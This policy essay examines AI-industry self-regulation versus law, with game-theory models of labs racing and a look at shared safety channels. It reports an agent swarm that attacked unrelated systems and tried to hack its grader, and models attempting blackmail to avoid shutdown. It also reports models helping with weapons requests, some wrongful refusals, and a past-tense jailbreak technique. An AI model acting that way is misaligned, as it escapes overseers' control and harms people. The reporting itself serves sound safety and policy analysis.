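# Can cooperation between AI companies take the place of regulation? Industry dialogue, voluntary commitments and the dispute over fear

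## What does it mean to answer AI risk with dialogue between companies?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) compete for customers, staff and investors, but they also talk to one another about its dangers. They share safety findings, draft common standards and make public promises. Some people in the industry and in government believe this cooperation can replace the kind of law that governs aircraft or medicines, while others believe competing companies cannot restrain themselves unless a government forces them to. The disagreement dates back to at least 2023 and became urgent in September 2026, when the heads of several leading companies called for slower development and six companies then signed a voluntary safety agreement at the White House.

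### The risks, the companies and the government

Misuse means that someone uses an AI model to cause harm, such as by getting its help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they fail to notice or cannot stop it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worries about both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) from the rival company OpenAI attacked computer systems unrelated to their assignment and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei fears that a more capable swarm, equally misdirected, could do catastrophic harm.

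Releasing AI systems too hastily makes either danger worse. A company that expects to lose customers to a faster rival has a reason to cut its testing short. Its rival then has the same reason, and companies across the industry become less careful. Amodei calls this a race to the bottom.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability reached so far, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models. Five frontier labs come up throughout the debate. OpenAI, led by Sam Altman, makes ChatGPT. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and have since presented it as the more careful of the two. The others are Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded, Mark Zuckerberg's Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI, which has been part of the rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. Microsoft also trains models and has taken its own position in the debate.

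Nvidia designs the chips on which most of these companies train and run their models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposes new AI laws. A rule or pact that slowed the labs would presumably also slow their orders for chips. That doesn't make Huang wrong, and the labs have interests too. The critic Dave Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public.

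The US government under President Donald Trump has mostly preferred working with companies to compelling them. In an executive order of June 2026, Trump told federal agencies to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on protecting computer systems and American technology (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which Trump called "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) interprets the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of safety failures. Under self-regulation, an industry sets, checks and enforces its own rules.

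California, New York and Illinois have already passed transparency laws for AI developers, which Anthropic supported, as Amodei recalls in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. So the American argument is more about how much more law AI companies need, and whether Congress should write it, than about whether they should face any law at all.

### From private talks to binding rules

"Dialogue" between AI companies can range from a phone call between two chief executives to a standing body with its own inspectors.

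| Response | Who writes the rule | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private talks | Nobody; there is at most an understanding | Nobody | Rivals trust the company less |
| Information sharing | The participating companies | The other participants, who see only what reaches them | The others may stop sharing |
| Joint standards | The companies together, often through an industry body | Each company for itself, or its rivals | Criticism from peers, at most expulsion |
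| Published promises | Each company, sometimes in a text it has negotiated with a government | Journalists, researchers and the public, from what the company discloses | Bad publicity |
| Outside audit | The company, or the company and its auditor | An external evaluator | An unfavourable report, if the evaluator is free to publish it |
| Co-regulation | Industry drafts and the state approves | An industry body or licensed private evaluators, under state supervision | Fines or exclusion from the market |
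| Binding rules | A legislature or a public agency | A public authority | Fines, court orders, a ban on release |

Amodei said at Dreamforce, a business conference in San Francisco, that Anthropic was in "a dialogue with the rest of the industry" about better standards and checks (Martin, 2026, *Sam Altman says world should trust AI firms to keep technology safe*). Private talks like this don't commit any company to anything, but companies can use them to settle what a later agreement should contain and to find out whether the others are serious.

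Information sharing is more concrete. In July 2023 seven companies promised the Biden administration, among other things, to tell one another about good safety practices and about how malicious users get round a model's safeguards. Five days later Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing this information. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the other three companies (Amazon, Meta and Inflection) had not joined.

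When companies adopt joint standards, they begin to limit what they do, and a firm can free ride by gaining from others' restraint without restraining itself. If four labs hold back a model for a month of testing and a fifth does not, the fifth reaches the market first and still benefits from whatever public trust the other four have earned. Musk's remedy is to let competitors inspect each other. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that rivals given a week or two with a new model would find its problems and would "have an incentive to keep the others honest". His proposal would also need some way to handle rivals' incentive to report problems that don't exist.

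The most ambitious joint standard now under discussion is pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Competitors would agree on how fast to improve their products, though Amodei insists that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. Many now take the form of a safety framework, a published policy stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The first frameworks appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had done so when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted them for its survey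 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

The value of such a promise depends a good deal on its wording. The 2023 commitments included red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what harm they can make it do. Ee and O'Brien point out that the companies never said explicitly how the results would affect release decisions. A company could therefore keep its word while releasing a model in which testers had found something alarming.

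In an outside audit, an external evaluator, meaning a person or organisation outside the company, tests its models or checks its safety practices. Some audits cover only the finished model that customers will use, while others also cover training, security and the models that the company runs internally. An embedded evaluator has ongoing access to the company, much as an employee does, and Amodei's plan would give these evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this arrangement. The Accord sits at about this point on the scale, since its one page of promises includes outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members.

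Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who depend on a lab for access, and who earn perhaps a fifth of what the lab staff beside them earn, will sooner or later apply for a job there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. The size of the pay gap is Karpf's own guess, and a lab could narrow it by paying evaluators more, though he would answer that evaluators paid by a lab are no more independent. The access problem is harder to solve, because a company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily.

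Co-regulation removes that option because the state gives force to rules that industry drafts or administers. Hassabis has proposed a standards body for frontier AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. He wrote that the industry would probably have to fund it so that it could afford skilled staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes another version, in which the government authorises and inspects private evaluators, who then test the models. Either scheme would be co-regulation only if the law backed it, since a standards body without legal backing would be another industry association.

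A binding rule is a legal requirement that a public authority or court can enforce with penalties. Some binding rules are light, such as a transparency law that only requires a company to disclose its safety procedures and report serious incidents. At the demanding end, Amodei wants Congress to treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Qualified third parties would test any model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three), and the government could block the release of a model that failed.

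The scale measures how hard it is for a company to leave an arrangement, not how strict the rules are. A private pact could in principle demand more than a weak statute. At every level up to and including outside audit, a company that finds the terms too burdensome can leave and suffer only embarrassment. From co-regulation onwards, it cannot leave and stay in business. Regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage, is a danger whether or not companies can leave. Karpf expects it wherever the industry picks its own monitors. Investors who oppose AI law have long complained, similarly, that the biggest companies will write legislation to suit themselves.

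### Replacement, complement or stopgap

People who put their hopes in dialogue between companies make three different claims for it, and they often slide from one to another.

The boldest claim for dialogue is that it can replace regulation. Altman came close to saying this at Dreamforce in September 2026, when he said the world "should trust that we are going to do the right thing" and that companies would slow down or stop if safety work fell behind. Huang told the same conference that "we don't need new laws or regulations", and Zuckerberg wrote that every lab already has both the ability and the incentive to act safely. But Huang and Zuckerberg rest their case on what each company will do alone, for fear of losing customers or, in Zuckerberg's version, of "significant liability", rather than on dialogue. Zuckerberg also kept Meta out of the talk of a joint slowdown. The liability he cites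 is itself a kind of law, but it works after the harm and deters less well when the harm could exceed what a company can pay.

A more modest claim is that dialogue complements regulation, because the companies know the technology, the state can compel compliance, and each needs the other. Most of the detailed proposals from the labs are of this type. Amodei asks for both coordination between companies and legislation. Altman talks of trust, but OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements while working with other labs on shared standards, so it would be unfair to conclude from one conference appearance that he wants dialogue to replace regulation. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, accepts pacing and embedded evaluators but objects to leaving control with "a handful of entities", and wants other countries and academic researchers to have a part in it.

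Another claim is that dialogue fills the gap until law arrives. Congress can take years to act, and AI changes a great deal in that time. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports Altman's statement that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from competition law, before working on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) goes further and presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as an early version of the law he wants, "steps which we hope to formalize over time". He also makes a respectable argument for not legislating too soon. He maintains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that a detailed statute written then might have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers.

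Evidence that companies regularly break their promises without consequences would severely weaken the claim that dialogue can replace regulation. It would be less of a problem for people who see dialogue as a complement to law, since such broken promises are the reason they want law. If dialogue is meant as a stopgap, the risk is that promises may reassure legislators enough that they never pass a law. Ee and O'Brien raised this possibility in 2023, writing that the White House commitments might turn out to be either a building block for regulation or a blocker to it.

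The history since then gives some grounds for the worry. In September 2023 a Senate leader asked a room of technology executives whether government needed to regulate AI, and all of them raised their hands. *The not-so-subtle self-interest behind tech warnings not to 'stifle innovation'* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that within a week, investors and other executives were warning that regulation would choke innovation and help China. Most of them had not been in the room, so the warnings were more a sign of a divided industry than a broken promise. Three years later the Accord referred only vaguely to future "laws or regulations". Amodei signed it and called it "a start", but Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled.

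### The quarrel over fear

The dispute is about tone as well as rules. Critics use the word doomerism for views or rhetoric that treat AI catastrophe as likely or inevitable, and they hold that it undermines cooperation and frightens legislators into bad laws. Huang puts the chance that AI will end the world by 2030 at zero and calls such predictions irresponsible; Revell (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*, reports that he wants governments to rely on existing laws. He also suspects the executives who issue the warnings of "ulterior reasons", a phrase quoted in the headline of Hong (2026), *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*. Others hold that companies cooperate only when something has alarmed them, and that the public is entitled to know what alarms the people who build the technology. Events in September 2026 fit this view. An Anthropic researcher resigned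 with a dire public warning, and within days executives who seldom agree were endorsing a slowdown. This is not proof, because the incident with OpenAI's agents had already shaken the same executives. Altman asked the public for trust, but he also said, "I think the world is right to be afraid of this."

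## Why is it hard for competitors to agree to be careful, and when does talking help?

Rivals who fear the same danger may still fail to slow down together. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was willing to advocate a pause in AI development if every company and country joined in. Amodei also said he would prefer a slowdown, but Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* quotes him as saying it is "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, explains this difficulty fairly precisely.

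### Two labs, two games

Suppose two labs each decide, without seeing the other's decision, whether to be careful or to race. A careful lab tests thoroughly and holds a model back if the tests go badly. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for a lab, counting profit, safety and anything else its leaders care about.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs are careful | 3 each | 4 each |
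| One races while the other is careful | Racer 5, careful lab 0 | Racer 3, careful lab 0 |
| Both labs race | 1 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab with a careful rival gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If the rival races, the lab gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is better whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3. This can happen even if both labs understand the danger perfectly. Talk alone doesn't change the outcome, because a lab that is certain its rival intends to be careful still does better by racing.

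In the assurance game, being careful alone is just as bad (0), but a lab with a careful rival would rather be careful too (4 against 3). This might be because its leaders want to avoid an accident, or because customers would desert a lab that raced alone. The best choice depends on *p*, the probability the lab gives to its rival being careful. Being careful yields 4*p* on average, while racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Being careful is therefore at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3.

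So a lab that is 60 per cent sure its rival will be careful will race, while one that is 70 per cent sure will be careful too. Two labs that would both prefer to be careful can end up racing because they distrust each other, and a credible conversation could be enough to prevent it.

### When rivals believe a promise

Economists call talk "cheap" when it has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff and commits nobody. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) call a stated intention self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed then wants to carry it out. They call it self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when telling the truth.

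In the prisoner's dilemma, the promise "We will be careful" is neither self-committing nor self-signalling. Even if its rival believes the promise, a lab does best by racing, and it wants its rival to be careful whatever it plans to do itself. In the assurance game the promise is self-committing, since a lab that expects its rival to be careful wants to be careful too. But it isn't self-signalling, because even a lab that secretly means to race gains from being believed, with a payoff of 3 rather than 2.

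The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded from a game of this kind that such promises are not credible. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge the strength of his argument but suspect that talking would still help the players coordinate a good deal. They note that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices, and that experiments generally support the suspicion that such talk helps them collude. They also mention studies in which people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes wanted to cooperate with anyone who cooperated with them. That finding is less reassuring for AI labs, because their stakes are much higher.

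Aumann's objection applies to the calls for a slowdown. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for one. A company in the lead gains if its rivals slow down, whether or not it does too, so its rivals learn little from the appeal. They can learn more from an action that would hurt a cheat. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for other labs to do the same. A lab planning to race in secret would want to avoid having them, provided they could see enough to catch it.

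### What makes care easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper they wrote at OpenAI, identify five factors that favour cooperation. One is trust, meaning a higher *p*. The others correspond to the four payoffs:

- *Shared upside:* labs gain more when all of them are careful.
- *Low exposure:* a lab loses less if it is careful and its rival isn't.
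- *Low advantage:* a lab gains less by racing against a careful rival.
- *Shared downside:* labs do worse when all of them race.

In the assurance game, moving any one of the four payoffs by one point in the helpful direction lowers the trust a lab needs from 2/3 to 1/2. Customers who pay more for safer products raise the payoff when both labs are careful and reduce the loss to a lab that is careful alone. Fines and liability lower the payoff from racing, whether a lab races alone or everybody does. They can also work in the prisoner's dilemma, where trust is not enough, because a penalty on racing of more than 2 points makes care the better choice whatever the rival does.

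Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leading companies are close together, because a small gain in speed can then change who is ahead. They also warn against taking the two-choice model too literally, because care comes in degrees, a company may underinvest in safety without realising it, and rivals may disagree about whether somebody has broken an agreement. They add that companies can cooperate on safety and remain competitors, for instance by agreeing on a minimum level of testing while competing over everything else.

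### Repetition, and how long cheating stays hidden

Labs deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them a way out of the prisoner's dilemma. Each can be careful for as long as the other is, and race permanently once it discovers that the other has cheated.

Write *T* for the lone racer's payoff (5), *R* for the payoff when both are careful (3) and *P* for the payoff when both race (1). Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab puts on the next period compared with the present one, and let *k* be the number of periods before its rival notices cheating. A lab that stays careful gets *R* in every period, worth *R*/(1 − *d*) in total. A cheat gets *T* for *k* periods and *P* from then on, worth [*T*(1 − *d*^*k*) + *P* *d*^*k*]/(1 − *d*). Care holds if the cheat gets no more than the careful lab, which simplifies to:

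*d*^*k* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

With the same payoffs and the same threatened response, *d* must be at least 0.5 if the rival notices after one period, 0.84 if it takes four periods and 0.94 if it takes twelve. An agreement that holds between two fairly impatient companies when they can see each other's conduct will therefore collapse if each can hide what it is doing for long enough. Verification helps make the promise worth keeping, and Amodei calls embedded evaluators "the key step for *verifiability*" in any pacing commitment. Talking also helps, because the labs need to agree on what counts as racing and how they will respond if they find it. Otherwise a misunderstanding could set off the race that both were trying to avoid.

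AI companies can hide much of their progress because they use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, and both firms risk a shared disaster once the more advanced firm's model gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose the firms have agreed to develop at speed *g*, but each sees the other's models only after a delay *L*. A firm that secretly goes to full speed builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond. If *g* is one half and the delay is six months, that lead equals three months of full-speed work. When the risk of disaster is neither very low nor very high, the firms can keep to speed *g* only if the delay is short enough, and evaluators who report on unreleased models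 shorten it.

The threat of retaliation fails if a lab that races in secret can get so far ahead that no rival ever catches up. The cheat then collects 5 (or more) in every later period, as though *k* were infinite. Greater patience no longer protects the agreement, because a patient lab also values a permanent lead more highly. Even a modest chance that the game ends makes an agreement harder to sustain. If a lab would otherwise weight the next period at 0.9, a 10 per cent chance per period of the game ending lowers that weight to 0.81, too low for an agreement with a four-period delay. The possibility of a permanent lead is one reason automated AI research worries people. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

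### The trouble with knowing where rivals stand

Even if faster detection helps, labs can make a race more dangerous by learning more about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reached this conclusion from a model of a single race to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

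Take two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2. The model's formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0 |
| Only their own capability | 33% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% |

This is because a leading team that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front, whereas a team that doesn't know the standings has less to gain from doing so. Lower enmity makes the race safer, and halving it reduces the 42 per cent risk to about 23 per cent. More teams usually make the race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the risk when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals' rises from 0 to 60 per cent. The ranking of the three cases can change, though, because full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own strength when enmity is low and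 capability matters little compared with risk-taking.

Knowing whether rivals are keeping their promises supports an agreement, but knowing who is ahead does not. In Armstrong and colleagues' model the teams race only once, so no team can respond to a rival's caution by being careful in turn, and a footnote acknowledges that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a lab had run the agreed tests without telling the lab's rivals how good the new model was. That would be harder under a pacing agreement, because the evaluator would have to check how fast the lab was progressing.

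Better information about rivals' conduct can also make matters worse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that would stop for good if they fully trusted each other, but suspect that a rival may never stop. When trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. When it is high, they almost always stop, and in between either outcome is possible. In that middle range, a firm that expects to learn quickly when its rival stops may prefer to let the rival go first. Faster detection therefore does harm if it leads both firms to wait, and it helps again only when it is fast enough to make waiting pointless.

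### More labs, free riders and outsiders

Most of these models have two players, but at least five labs are at the frontier. Suppose that in the assurance game a careful lab gets its payoff of 4 only if all four of its rivals are careful, and that it treats their choices as independent. It then needs to be about 90 per cent sure that each rival will be careful, up from 67 per cent with a single rival, because 0.9⁴ is roughly 2/3.

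Punishment also becomes harder to target. Four careful labs can punish a free rider only by racing too, which hurts all of them. If the free rider is small, they may sensibly tolerate it. But each of the four can then see that cheating goes unpunished, and may consider cheating too.

A rival that never joined the agreement poses a different problem, because it has no promise to break and may not care about the members' good opinion. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how long a leader can pause before such a rival catches up. Gan has countries in mind, with China as the usual American worry, but the leader and follower could be any competitors. The follower starts six months behind and keeps racing after the leader halts. It needs twelve months to catch up, because about four fifths of its progress initially comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and it has less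 to learn this way as the gap closes. The leader can therefore pause for longer than its six-month lead suggests, though not indefinitely. Gan also finds that rules which slow only the leader can raise the total risk, by letting the follower draw level just when the technology is most dangerous.

A pause can still fail later even if the outsider joins. The supply of computing power keeps growing during a joint pause, so a party that secretly breaks the agreement needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's main example, that time falls from twelve months at the start to under six after two years. With less warning, the parties need heavier monitoring, and after about nineteen months it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last almost thirty-two months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never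 work. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and aren't forecasts, but the mechanism looks sound. It suggests that negotiators should expect any pause to need tighter checks as it goes on.

### Which game are the labs in?

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game differ in what a lab would do if it were confident that its rivals were being careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) points to the risk of defeat for any lab that slows down alone, and Fortune (2026) reports experts saying much the same. But a careful lab with racing rivals gets 0 in both games, so this evidence doesn't distinguish them. Altman's remark to reporters that pacing is "in everyone's interest" and what Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos don't distinguish them either, since both games reward joint care above joint racing.

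How hard it is for labs to agree to be careful depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find two thresholds for the rate at which racing brings on disaster. Let α measure how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. Between that threshold and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both stable, much as in the assurance game. Above the upper threshold, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. The firms in this model care about disaster only because it ends their profits, so leaders who also care about the harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

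Some labs may not even see a dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Joint safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. A lab whose leaders put the risk well below the equivalent real-world figure would regard joint restraint as a waste, and it would need evidence about the danger, rather than assurances from its rivals, to change its mind.

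The game may also vary with the subject. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from the assumption that rival powers value their relative capability above absolute safety. That assumption fits a contest over speed, but it fits the choice of a test for biological weapons risk much less well, since a lab that adopts a better test gives up little of its competitive position. Similarly, *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, another name for the assurance game. If this is right, companies can probably agree on common testing standards by talking, but will need inspection and some penalty to keep to a common speed.

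The labs' actions so far are suggestive at best. Axios reported that OpenAI paused its own training after its agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026. The pause may show that a lab will be careful without any promise from its rivals, but a company also has selfish reasons to repair a security failure, and a brief pause sets it back little. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. That is a good reason to sign if the labs are in an assurance game, but a poor one if they are in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

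Better evidence would come from a lab that had reliable proof that its rivals were holding back and a real chance to overtake them without being detected. If it held back anyway, and outside evaluators later confirmed this, the assurance game would describe the situation better. If labs kept to the agreed pace only where evaluators could see them, the prisoner's dilemma would be the better fit.

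## What channels exist between AI companies, and what passes through them?

AI companies exchange information through an industry body, occasional projects between two companies and, since the late summer of 2026, talks among three. Most of this information concerns attackers and test methods. Very little of it would help a lab judge whether a rival was taking less care than agreed, and an agreement to be careful lasts longer when each lab can see whether the others are keeping to it.

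### The Frontier Model Forum

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In June 2026, the Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six members to a US House subcommittee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). xAI and Nvidia, which both signed the Accord, are not among them.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, has a track record on safety and means to contribute. The safety condition stops a careless firm from benefiting from the Forum's reputation, but it also denies that firm warnings it may need more than the members do. All six board members work for member companies, most in policy jobs. The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year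 and $3 million in 2025, which is very little for companies of this size.

Its public work consists mainly of short briefs and longer technical reports. Four of the reports cover how to put a safety framework into practice: how to test for dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds, which safeguards to add, and how to use outside assessors. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on how much biological skill a model can have before it needs further assessment or stronger safeguards. Another, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological tests into those suitable to publish, those only trusted experts should see, and those a company should keep to itself.

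Anyone can read these documents, and smaller labs can copy what they find useful. It is harder to tell how closely the Forum's members follow them. The Forum's mandate covers best practice, research and information sharing, but not inspecting its members.

The Forum's founders have also helped to pay for tests that many companies can use. They and several philanthropists financed the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One product of the fund is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help someone troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Company safety teams, regulators and academics all have access to it, so a company can now base a claim that its model is safe in this respect on a test that outsiders have also seen.

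### Warnings in confidence

In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year settling its scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement is voluntary, and the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

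- *Vulnerabilities:* weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its developer has forbidden) or corrupted training data.
- *Threats:* attempts to steal or tamper with a model, including who is behind them and how they work.
- *Capabilities of concern:* abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

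If a lab discovers a prompt that gets past its safeguards, it can share the prompt with the other five, which can then test their own models against it and fix any weakness before attackers find it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could come from an honest researcher or somebody planning an attack.

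The Forum doesn't say how many warnings its members have exchanged or which companies sent them, and it gives no example of a flaw fixed as a result. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But a yearly count for each company would reveal nothing useful to them, and without one, outsiders can't tell whether all six send warnings or some only receive them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scores companies on their 2023 promises, counts information as shared with other companies only if it goes beyond what the company has told the public. By that standard, the confidential channel matters far more than the Forum's publications, but outsiders can't check it.

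People who want more sharing disagree about whether to build on this channel. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, argues that sharing must "move beyond high-level promises of cooperation" and proposes a dedicated centre that could collect incident reports and remove identifying details before passing them on. Meserole told Congress a month earlier that strengthening existing channels would be faster than setting up new institutions. He runs one of those channels, so he isn't neutral, but he is probably right that companies confide more readily in people they already know. The Forum could strengthen his case by publishing more about what its channel has achieved.

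Copying of their models by other companies gives the labs another reason to cooperate. In adversarial distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a more powerful "teacher", in breach of the teacher's terms of use. Meserole warned that the student acquires the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* estimates that a student can reach 80 to 90 per cent of a frontier model's performance with far less computing power, and describes American labs joining forces against the practice.

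Even labs that cared nothing about safety would want to share this information. A cheap copy of one company's model takes customers from all of them, and a lab reveals little about its own plans by describing how somebody tried to copy its model. The sharing may well make the public safer, but it is weak evidence that the same companies would cooperate where safety cost them money. Competition authorities are also interested in this sharing. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) quotes the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division as saying that his team talks about information sharing among AI companies "every single day".

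### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and they published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already available to customers. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models that would have interfered with the tests.

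OpenAI (2025) compared the two Claude models with its own four in several areas:

| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | Simulated users try to extract a password from the model's instructions | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | Both Claude models, o3 and o4-mini mostly resisted; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
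| Avoiding invented facts | Questions about people and obscure facts, with no access to the web | The Claude models refused as many as 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 staged tasks that tempt the model to cheat or lie, each run 100 times | Almost no difference between the two companies |

The comparisons are rougher than they appear in the table. OpenAI's staff read the jailbreak failures by hand and concluded that most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini came from the automatic grader's mistakes. They had also developed almost all the scheming tasks by testing them on OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, so the tasks may have missed situations in which Claude was more likely to scheme.

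AI companies gain from telling each other about the jailbreaks they find, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model will probably work on a rival's too. For example, the jailbreak that worked best on Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 was to ask how people did something harmful in the past, instead of how to do it now. It also worked regularly on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and at least once on o4-mini.

Anthropic's tests concentrated on how models behave under pressure or with users who have harmful aims. According to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Claude-based agents conducted 50 investigations of each model, each about 100 conversational turns long. Researchers also wrote scenarios by hand in which a model had an opportunity to do harm. o3 behaved better than Opus 4 in most respects. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini helped simulated users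 with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks much more readily than the Claude models or o3 did. All the models would attempt blackmail to keep themselves running if the scenario gave them a clear opportunity and a strong enough motive. o3 refused wrongly in about 4 per cent of extreme cases, compared with less than 1 per cent for Sonnet 4.

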